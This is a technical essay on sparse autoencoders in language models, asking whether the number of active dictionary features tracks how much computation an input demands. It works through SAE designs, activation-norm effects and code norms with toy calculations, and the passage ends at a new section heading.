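# Counting active dictionary features as a measure of how much computation an input demands

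## Sparse dictionaries and the ways to count active features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned parts, called features. These come from a dictionary of thousands or even millions of features, of which only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on any one word. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, developed SAEs to get parts that a person can recognise and name. In many SAEs the number of active features varies from word to word. If a hard question activates more features than an easy one, counting them would also measure how difficult an input is for the model, or how much computation the answer takes.

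### How an SAE rebuilds an activation vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a few dozen layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector is 2,048 to 5,120 numbers long in the models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) fitted with SAEs. Each layer adds to the vector twice, first through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately.

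A single number in an activation vector rarely means anything by itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states the two hypotheses that work on SAEs starts from. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors. The second is that it fits in more concepts than the vector has numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, an activation vector is a sum of concept directions, each with some strength, and the task is to find out which directions are in the sum.

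An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

Here E holds a row of learned weights for each feature, b holds one learned offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

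x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The result x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights on a very large number of activation vectors so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead of the number of active features because that number changes only in jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slope of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it.

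In a toy example, activation vectors have three numbers, the dictionary has six features, and c = 0. Token A has the vector (3, 4, 0.5) and token B has (2, 1, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Offset | Strength on A | Strength on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 2) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
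| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 1, −2) | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

For feature 4 on token A, the encoder computes 3 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 5. On token B it computes 2 + 1 − 4 − 1 = −2, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder rebuilds A as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), which misses the 0.5 in A's last coordinate and gives a squared error of 0.25. It rebuilds B exactly from three features.

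### The count, its average and the code norms

The active feature count of a token is the number of features with non-zero strength on it. Papers write this count as ‖f‖₀ and call it L0. Token A has a count of 1 and token B has a count of 3.

L0 can also mean the average number of active features per input, which is what most papers report. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use this definition for SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For the toy dictionary, the average is 2, although neither token has exactly 2 active features. Similarly, a published L0 of 100 could mean that every token has 100 active features or that the counts range from 5 to 400. Only the spread around the average can give information about individual inputs, and papers seldom report it.

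Two other measures use the strengths. The L1 code norm is their sum, and the L2 code norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Token A scores 5 on both. Token B scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 on L1 and √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 on L2. So B has three times as many active features as A, the same L1 norm and a smaller L2 norm. A claim that hard inputs produce "more activity" is therefore ambiguous without a specified measure.

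Because their L1 norms are equal, both tokens add the same penalty to the loss, 0.5 at λ = 0.1, although one uses a single feature and the other three. The penalty also lowers the code norms, an effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call shrinkage. For one feature present with strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, slightly below the true strength. If the active features are at right angles, each loses λ/2. The L1 norm then falls short by 50λ for a token with 100 active features but by only 10λ for a token with 20, so shrinkage makes it harder to find a higher code norm where many features are active.

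Code norms also depend on how the dictionary's directions are scaled. Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction lowers the norm without changing the reconstruction. Most designs prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and define a feature's strength as the encoder's output times the length of its direction.

Another weakness of the count is that a feature with strength 0.01 adds as much to it as a feature with strength 5. Burget (2024) noted in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* that Templeton's dictionaries had more active features than the usual rule of thumb of 20 to 100. Joseph Bloom replied that weakly active features might be contributing little to the reconstruction, and proposed a study that removes them afterwards. He also thought the "true L0" might be very high.

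A count, such as the 3 for token B, depends on both the activation vector and the dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point to an extreme case in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. An SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a count of 1, but explain nothing.

### Which designs let the count vary

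In the ReLU design with an L1 penalty, shown in the equations above, a feature is active whenever its weighted sum is above zero. Nothing limits the number of active features on a single token, so the count can vary. Part of this variation may be noise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jumping Ahead* that when a concept is absent, its weighted sum is low but not always negative, and under ReLU even a small positive sum makes the feature active.

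TopK SAEs remove the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. The experimenter chooses a number k in advance, and the encoder computes all the weighted sums, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues report that for reasonable k these are almost always positive, so every token has k active features, and the count can't show that the last step of a proof is more difficult than a comma.

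Other quantities in a TopK SAE can still vary. With k = 2, token B would lose feature 2 and have a squared error of 1, so the reconstruction error might be higher for an input with many concepts. Feature strengths can also vary, as can the number of distinct features active across a set of texts. *Qwen-Scope* uses this last quantity to assess how broad a benchmark is, taking the union of the features active on the final token of each question. That union grows as questions are added, and it doesn't measure how many features any one question needs.

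BatchTopK relaxes the limit. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, process n tokens at a time and keep the n × k largest strengths in the whole batch. If tokens A and B form a batch and k is 2, the four largest strengths are 5, 2, 2 and 1. One belongs to A and three to B, so the counts differ while their average is fixed at 2. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the selection within the batch, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between the two methods formally. TopK corresponds to a separate penalty per feature for each input, set at whatever level yields exactly k features, and BatchTopK corresponds to one penalty for all inputs. A difference in feature counts between inputs is meaningful only if the penalty is the same for all of them.

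JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. They set a feature's weighted sum to zero if it is below the threshold and leave it unchanged if it is above. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features, λ‖f‖₀, instead of their summed strengths, and use an approximate slope near the threshold to make training possible. The number of active features can vary from token to token, and each one always adds λ to the training loss.

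To reach a chosen average count T, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained SAEs with a variant of this penalty, λ(‖f‖₀/T − 1)². *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a penalty of the same form. With a target of 50, a token with 30 active features and a token with 70 incur the same penalty, whereas under the plain version their penalties would be 30λ and 70λ. The variant as written therefore discourages unusually low counts as well as high ones, which matters when comparing counts. This effect is indirect because the penalty acts on the thresholds, and each threshold is the same for all tokens. Counts in these dictionaries still vary, though possibly less than they would under the plain penalty.

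A transcoder differs from an SAE in what it has to reproduce. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the ReLU encoder, the decoder and the L1 penalty. They feed in the vector that enters a feed-forward block and measure the error against what the block puts out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

MLP(x) is the output of the block. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a transcoder's count can vary from input to input. It is closer to a measure of computation than an SAE's count, because it gives the number of features needed to imitate a processing step rather than to describe a state. The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 come in two versions, one of which has an extra direct path from input to output. This path handles the linear part of the block's work, so the count excludes that part.

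| Source | Model | Design | Average L0 | Count varies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | ReLU, L1 penalty | under 300 | yes |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | TopK | 32 to 512 | no |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | TopK | 50 or 100 | no |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 16, 32 or 64 | yes |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | near 20, 75 and 150 in the human ratings | yes |
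| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU with a target | 10 to 150 | yes, around the target |

Researchers choose these averages. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range because earlier work found the most interpretable features there, and they trained SAEs with averages up to 1,000. Nobody derived the range from the number of concepts a model holds, and a poor choice affects what the features mean.

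The design also limits which models a researcher can study with ready-made dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open collections and lists TopK for Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, and JumpReLU for both Gemma Scope releases and its own SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

### Four things a count might track

Talk of "hard" or "complex" inputs runs together at least four quantities.

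Task difficulty is how hard a problem is by an outside standard, such as the grade level of a mathematics question or the share of people who get it wrong. Uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, usually measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Required computation is the set of operations, or the number of sequential steps, that the model needs to produce its answer.

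A prediction can be uncertain without being difficult. After "I tossed a fair coin and it landed on", a good model splits its probability about evenly between heads and tails. The entropy is one bit, the maximum for two options, but there is nothing to work out and no expert could predict the result better.

When a confident prediction fails, surprisal is high even though uncertainty was low. Suppose a model puts 99% on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and 1% on "Lyon". The entropy is 0.08 bits, but if the next token is "Lyon", its surprisal is 6.6 bits. A count of active features taken at "Lyon" can respond to that token, but a count taken at "is" cannot, because the model computes the activation vector there before the next token arrives.

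An obscure quiz question is difficult without needing much computation. Hardly anyone knows the maiden name of a minor composer's mother, but a model that has stored the fact may need only a single lookup. An easy question can also need a lot of computation. For example, a coin starts heads up, and someone reads out forty instructions, each of them "turn" or "leave". A child can work out which side ends up on top, and only one answer is right, so the question is easy and a competent model is certain of its answer. But the answer depends on all forty instructions, and changing any one of them flips it.

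In ordinary test sets, harder mathematics problems tend to be longer, contain rarer words, leave the model less certain, and take more steps. A count of active features that rises with grade level could reflect any of these, and we can tell which only by comparing problems while holding some of them fixed.

### The hypothesis

The best argument for counting features starts from the idea that an activation vector is a sum of directions, each representing a concept. In the middle of a hard problem, a model has to represent what the problem states, what it asks for, a partial result, and perhaps two rival answers, while an easy input involves fewer concepts. An SAE that has learned a direction for each concept and applies the same penalty per active feature to every token will therefore need more features to reconstruct the vector from the hard problem. On this view, the count measures how many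 concepts the model is handling at once, and it rises with difficulty because having more to handle is a large part of what makes a problem difficult. The argument is stronger for a transcoder, because its features have to account for what the layer does.

Bussmann and colleagues come close to this when they write that BatchTopK can allocate more features to complex samples and fewer to simpler ones, and Barez and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey. The evidence for it is a plot of the number of active features per token. The counts range from one to more than 80, with a peak at the low end from the marker at the start of each text. Nothing precedes that marker, so the model has little to represent there. The plot shows that counts vary widely when the design allows it, and that a nearly empty state needs few features. But Bussmann and colleagues had no measure of complexity apart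 from the count, so the plot doesn't show whether a hard algebra problem needs more features than an easy one.

The argument also depends on concepts and features matching roughly one to one, and there are known exceptions. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word covers it. The count is then one, although two concepts are present. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, can also change counts. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features.

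The forty coin instructions raise a different problem. Someone following them only has to remember which side is currently up. If a model works the same way and writes out each step, its count of active features can stay flat from the first instruction to the last, however long the list.

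## What theory predicts, including the effect of activation norm

### State and computation

The forty coin instructions need a lot of computation but very little memory. An active feature count describes a model's state at one layer for one token, so it is evidence about how much computation an input requires only if the count rises with that computation.

A standard dense transformer does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, because each token passes through all of its layers and weights. In the operation counts of *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), everything except self-attention takes the same number of operations per token, and self-attention depends on the length of the sequence. A token late in a long text therefore takes more operations than an early one, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a sum. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*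 (2026) treats this as the normal case and designs with a variable amount of computation as a recent development. FlexiDepth, one of the variable designs reviewed in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), adds a router that chooses how many layers each token uses. Repetitive or formulaic tokens often need fewer layers than uncertain ones. In such a model, the number of layers used already measures computation without a dictionary.

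A standard model might still make more use of its fixed arithmetic on harder inputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested for this in Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed at later tokens. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by this effect. The score should rise with difficulty if harder problems need longer chains of steps, but it stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that require combining more and more facts. This is evidence against harder problems using deeper layers. They might still use more features within each layer, because the average layer number can stay the same while the activity inside the layers changes.

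Most SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. If layer 5 retrieves the name "Paris", a Paris feature may still be active at layer 20, even if no layer has used it since. The residual stream can also hold facts about the whole text, for example that it is in French or that it is a contract. An SAE encodes each token separately, so it needs active features for these facts at every token. Eight such features that stay active through a contract of 1,000 tokens add 8,000 to the total count, even if the model computed each fact only once. Two equally difficult texts can therefore have different counts because of their language or genre.

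Adding up counts from several layers makes the problem worse. With a separate SAE at each layer, a name that stays in the residual stream from layer 5 to layer 20 adds 16 to the sum. Using a single dictionary for all layers and counting each distinct feature once may not solve this. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They found that, for a given token, individual features were often active at only one layer, though they had expected a feature to switch on at one layer and stay on. This result was much the same when they first converted each layer's vectors to a common basis. Yet the vectors at neighbouring layers were similar, and more so in larger models. The most natural reading is that much of the same content gets a different feature at the next layer, so counting distinct features would also count that content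 twice.

A transcoder avoids part of this problem because its features reconstruct what a feed-forward block adds. The name from layer 5 needs no feature at layer 20 unless the block there writes it again. Transcoder features are therefore closer to operations, although they leave out attention. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature of this transcoder reads from one layer and can write to all later ones, so a result that several layers build up together may need only one feature.

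Even then, the number of features may not reflect the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same output, and common sparsity penalties can reward this. Counting steps in the transcoder would then give a lower number than the model actually takes.

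### The threshold for an active feature

Suppose that a dictionary's directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, which makes it orthonormal. Subtract the constant c from the activation vector, and let aᵢ be the coefficient of what remains on direction i, meaning its extent along that direction. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared error is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, and so is the L1 penalty:

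loss = Σ [(aᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ|fᵢ|] + a part that no feature can change

We can therefore find the best strength for each feature on its own. For a positive fᵢ this is the shrinkage calculation again: the slope −2(aᵢ − fᵢ) + λ is zero at fᵢ = aᵢ − λ/2. That solution is positive only if aᵢ is greater than λ/2. For a smaller positive coefficient the loss rises as soon as fᵢ leaves zero, so the best strength is zero:

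fᵢ = aᵢ − λ/2 if aᵢ > λ/2, and fᵢ = 0 if 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ λ/2

If the code allows negative strengths, the same rule applies to negative coefficients with the signs reversed. A feature is then active only if the absolute value of its coefficient exceeds λ/2, which is also the amount of shrinkage. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in a theorem about reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

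A penalty on the number of active features, as in JumpReLU SAEs, gives a similar rule with a different threshold. Keeping a feature at full strength adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds aᵢ² in squared error. Keeping it therefore gives a lower loss if |aᵢ| is greater than √λ, and the penalty does not shrink the features that are kept.

Under either penalty, the active feature count is the number of coefficients above a fixed threshold. This partly supports the hypothesis, because if a hard input adds concepts to the vector, each with a coefficient well above the threshold, the count rises by the number of concepts added. But anything else that pushes coefficients over the threshold also raises the count.

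Real SAEs follow the rule only roughly, because a dictionary with more directions than the vector has dimensions can't have them all at right angles, and because the encoder computes its strengths in one pass without searching for the minimum. The rule is most useful for predicting whether a change in the vector should raise or lower the count.

### Longer vectors have more active features

An activation vector with coefficients 3, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 has four active features at a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1. Doubling the vector gives 6, 4, 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so all five features are active. Halving the original gives 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only two are active, because 0.5 doesn't exceed the threshold. The count changes even though all three vectors point in the same direction and contain the same concepts in the same proportions.

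To the next layer of the model, the three vectors are almost the same. Most modern transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, usually with a step called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖, multiplied coordinate by coordinate by learned weights

Here d is the length of the list and ‖x‖ is the activation norm. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives the same result for a vector and its double. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms. The norm still has some influence, because the direction of a longer vector is harder for later layers to change. But an SAE on the residual stream receives the vector before the rescaling, so its count depends on the norm, which has little effect on the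 model's output.

BatchTopK has the same problem, since it selects the largest coefficients across the whole batch. If a batch contains the original vector and its double, with k = 3, BatchTopK keeps the six largest coefficients, which are 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1.2. Four belong to the longer vector and two to the shorter one.

Naihin and Stambler measured the effect of activation norm in Qwen3-8B. They trained a standard BatchTopK SAE with an average of 80 active features per token, and a second SAE whose encoder scores features mainly by the cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and the activation vector. The two reconstructed the activation vectors equally well overall. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 working features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of the activations of these unmatched features fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. On tokens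 where features found only in the cosine SAE were active, the standard SAE used 328 features per token and the cosine SAE used 122. This is strong evidence that the norm can cause large differences in feature count within ordinary text. However, the standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries information there.

Norms differ most at the first token of a text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in standard GPT-2 models is close to ten times that of other tokens, and that one layer raises it from about 500 to 3,600. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the usual level in Llama-3.1-8B and at 11 times in Gemma-3-12b. Tokens at document boundaries can be just as unusual. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*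 (2026) found them to be 37 times the size of regular tokens in a model with normalisation before each block.

None of this is related to difficulty. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the token there. In models that put the same marker at the start of every text, that vector is the same for a nursery rhyme and a proof.

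The norm also grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. Over the five layers examined in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Llama had the smallest norms at each of those layers, and the other two models' norms were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large. With the same penalty on unscaled vectors, a later layer or a model with larger norms would have more active features for this reason alone.

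A very large norm doesn't always have the same effect as doubling the vector. Doubling scales up every coefficient, whereas massive activations, the outliers behind the largest norms, mainly increase one. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In an orthonormal dictionary that includes this direction, even a hundredfold increase along it adds at most one active feature. This may be why the start marker had very few active features in the BatchTopK plot by Bussmann and colleagues, despite its large norm.

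Trained TopK SAEs can instead use many features to represent one large component. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs pointed partly along the dominant direction. Together these features rebuilt one large component, and their parts in other directions could cancel out, so it would be badly wrong to count them as 63 concepts. TopK does not penalise strength, so a sum of many such features does as well as a single feature that points exactly the right way. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because the others need a larger total strength.

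Dropping the first token from the data is a common precaution. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur at other positions.

### Designs that remove the effect of the norm

The safest fix is to give every token the same norm before encoding. *Llama Scope* (2024) rescales each input to length √D, where D is the number of coordinates, and for its transcoders it rescales the outputs too. Gao and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on vectors taken just after layer normalisation, partly so that large vectors wouldn't count for more in training. With either method, doubling the original vector leaves the encoder's input unchanged.

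*Gemma Scope* (2024) uses a weaker normalization, dividing all vectors from one place in the model by a single fixed number chosen so that their average squared norm is one. This makes norms comparable across layers but keeps the relative differences between tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs were also not trained on the start marker, so a feature count at that token would be hard to interpret in any case.

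Activation norm has little effect on which features TopK selects, even without rescaled inputs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that lengthening a token's vector multiplies all its feature scores by the same factor, so the top k features stay the same. The scaling is exact only if the encoder adds no offsets, but the count is k either way.

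The cosine SAEs score a feature by multiplying the cosine by the activation norm raised to a learned power. A power of 1 gives the standard score, and a power of 0 ignores the norm. When all features shared one power, its learned value was about 0.26, so doubling the norm raises a feature's score by about 20% instead of 100%, before any offset.

| Dictionary | Selection of features | Treatment of the norm | Count for a doubled vector |
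|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | one fixed number for all tokens | higher |
| Naihin and Stambler, standard | BatchTopK | none between tokens | higher |
| Naihin and Stambler, cosine | BatchTopK | score depends weakly on norm | slightly higher |
| Llama Scope | TopK in training | same length for every token | same |
| Gao and colleagues | TopK | layer normalisation of every token | same |

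The TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues give inputs equal norms, but they also fix the number of active features, so the count can't show differences between inputs. In Gemma Scope the count can vary, but the inputs keep their differences in norm. Rescaling the inputs to a trained dictionary could distort the counts, because its thresholds fit the scale used in training. A researcher can instead record each token's activation norm and compare easy and hard inputs with similar norms. If hard inputs have more active features only because their vectors are longer, the difference in counts will disappear, and measuring the norm would have been enough without a dictionary.

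### What the code norms measure

The L2 code norm is largely the activation norm under another name. The rebuilt vector minus the constant c is a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ. If the directions have length one, its squared length is

‖x̂ − c‖² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢfⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), where the second sum runs over pairs with i ≠ j

The first sum is the squared L2 code norm. The second is zero if the active directions are at right angles to each other. If the reconstruction is also good, the L2 code norm nearly equals the norm of the centred activation x − c. In the toy dictionary, token A had an L2 code norm of 5 and an activation norm of 5.02, and both norms were exactly 3 for token B.

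*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this with an error bound. For a dictionary of h features, the squared activation norm differs from the squared L2 code norm by at most ε(h − 1) times the latter, where ε is the largest overlap |dᵢ · dⱼ| between any two feature directions. With 16,384 features, this bound is of little use unless ε is below about 0.00006. But only active features contribute to the sum, so h can be replaced by the number of active features. With 50 active features and ε = 0.01, the worst-case error is 49%. The typical error is much smaller because positive and negative overlaps cancel. For equally strong features with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the expected error is about √(2/2304), or 3%.

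In trained dictionaries, the L2 code norm isn't always this close to the activation norm. Lee and colleagues plotted the two norms against each other for public SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, and found inputs with code norms well above or below the activation norm. Overlapping features whose parts cancel, like the ones Delisle and Tan found, would raise the code norm. Still, if hard inputs have a larger L2 code norm, researchers need to compare it with the activation norm before attributing the difference to the features. If every input has the same activation norm, the L2 code norm can't vary much.

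Lee and colleagues also note that, in the special case where every active feature has a strength of exactly 1, the squared L2 norm of the code equals the number of active features. If the dictionary's directions are also nearly orthogonal, the count and the activation norm would be almost the same measurement.

The L1 code norm has a little more to add. For k active features with positive strengths,

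L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √k · L2

The left inequality holds because the square of the sum of the strengths is the sum of their squares plus products that can't be negative. The right inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality when all k strengths are equal. For token B this reads 3 ≤ 5 ≤ 5.2. So the L1 norm can rise because the vector is longer, or because its strength is spread more evenly over more features. The count alone doesn't determine the L1 norm. Lawson and colleagues' SAEs all used 32 active features, yet the mean L1 norm ranged from 66.5 for Pythia-70m to 255.5 for Gemma 2 2B.

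Dividing L1 by L2 separates the two causes. The square of this ratio lies between 1 and k and equals k when all the strengths are equal, so it works as an effective number of features. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the L1/L2 ratio for this reason, though it applies the ratio to one feature across many tokens.

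The ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of the norm under an L1 penalty, as the earlier example shows once we subtract 0.5 from each coefficient above the threshold:

| Vector | Activation norm | Strengths | Count | L1 | L2 | (L1/L2)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.9 | 1, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Original | 3.8 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Doubled | 7.6 | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 5 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

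The threshold removes small coefficients before the ratio is computed. The ratio is less sensitive to the norm than the count is, but it still rises by about 60% from the first row to the last, even though the vectors differ only in length. Comparisons between dictionaries are even harder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording how each dictionary centres and normalises its inputs and scales its directions.

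### Computation spread over many directions

So far the number of concepts in a vector has been fixed and only its length has changed. The hypothesis concerns the case where a harder input involves more concepts. A result by Ma and colleagues implies that the number of active features can then fall as well as rise.

Their model of a reasoning activation has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which appears in many pieces of written reasoning and always has the same direction v₁. The second part represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning with the same meaning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It lies along m other directions, all at right angles, and its coefficient on each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance b²/m. Its expected squared size is therefore b², whatever m is. A larger m lowers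 the concentration by dividing the same expected total among more, smaller coefficients.

Ma and colleagues assume an orthonormal dictionary that contains all the right directions, so that it could rebuild h perfectly without a penalty. With an L1 penalty, the threshold rule applies. The cue survives with strength a − λ/2 as long as a is greater than λ/2. For the spread-out part, with u = λ√m/(2b), the theorem gives an upper limit on the expected squared size of its code:

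expected squared size ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u

The exponential makes this limit shrink very fast as m grows, because a typical coefficient has size b/√m while the threshold stays at λ/2. Once the typical coefficient is far below the threshold, the code omits nearly all of the second part, even though that part may make up most of the vector.

Ma and colleagues wanted to explain why SAE features that seem to detect reasoning may only detect words that go with it, which they then tested by inserting such words into ordinary text. They didn't calculate feature counts, but their model gives them directly. The chance that one coefficient exceeds the threshold in size is 2(1 − Φ(u)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected number of active features is

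expected count = 2m(1 − Φ(u))

The table shows this calculation for λ/b = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25b. The retained share is the expected squared size of the code divided by b². The last column gives the count for a vector twice as long and the same penalty.

| Directions m | Typical coefficient | Expected count | Share retained | Expected count, doubled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50b | 2.5 | 42% | 3.2 |
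| 16 | 0.25b | 5.1 | 15% | 9.9 |
| 64 | 0.125b | 2.9 | 1.2% | 20.3 |
| 144 | 0.083b | 0.4 | 0.04% | 19.2 |

As the computation spreads over more directions, the count first rises because more features are above the threshold, then falls because the coefficients become so small that almost none are above it. The count peaks at about 5.3, near m = 23. An input whose content is spread over 144 directions therefore has fewer active features than one spread over 4, and the cue adds at most one to either count. An L0 penalty gives a curve of the same shape, with √λ as the threshold.

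The last column also shows how much differences in norm can distort the count. In the earlier example of a vector with a few large coefficients, doubling the length raised the count from 4 to 5. With 64 directions, it raises the expected count from 2.9 to 20.3, and with 144, from 0.4 to 19.2. When many coefficients lie just below the threshold, a small change in length can move many of them across it. If the representations of difficult inputs really are more spread out, their counts are also the most sensitive to norm.

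These numbers depend on several assumptions, and the strongest is that the second part has no structure. If certain combinations of directions often occur together, training can give each combination its own feature, with a coefficient large enough to pass the threshold. The real count would then depend on how familiar the combination is, and an unusual problem might activate fewer features than a routine one. The calculation also counts both positive and negative coefficients. A dictionary with ReLU keeps only positive ones, so these counts would be half as large unless it had a second feature for each opposite direction. The calculation also uses the number of directions to measure the amount of computation, which the coin example shows can fail. Ma and colleagues call their model intentionally simplified and don't claim that it describes how SAEs train.

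With TopK, the count stays at K, and any of the spread-out part that the code does not retain becomes reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share retained is at most (K/m)(2 ln(2m) + 2), which is 25% for K = 50 and m = 4,000.

The reconstruction error can also help interpret a low count under the other designs. A vector with one strong concept and one with 144 weak concepts can both have a count near one, but the SAE reconstructs the first almost completely and misses nearly all of the second. The comparison has to use the error as a share of the centred vector's squared length, because doubling a vector quadruples the squared error if the SAE misses the same share of it. Massive activations can distort this share too. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained,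 and most of the content is likely to be outside that direction.

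## How the sparsity setting determines the count

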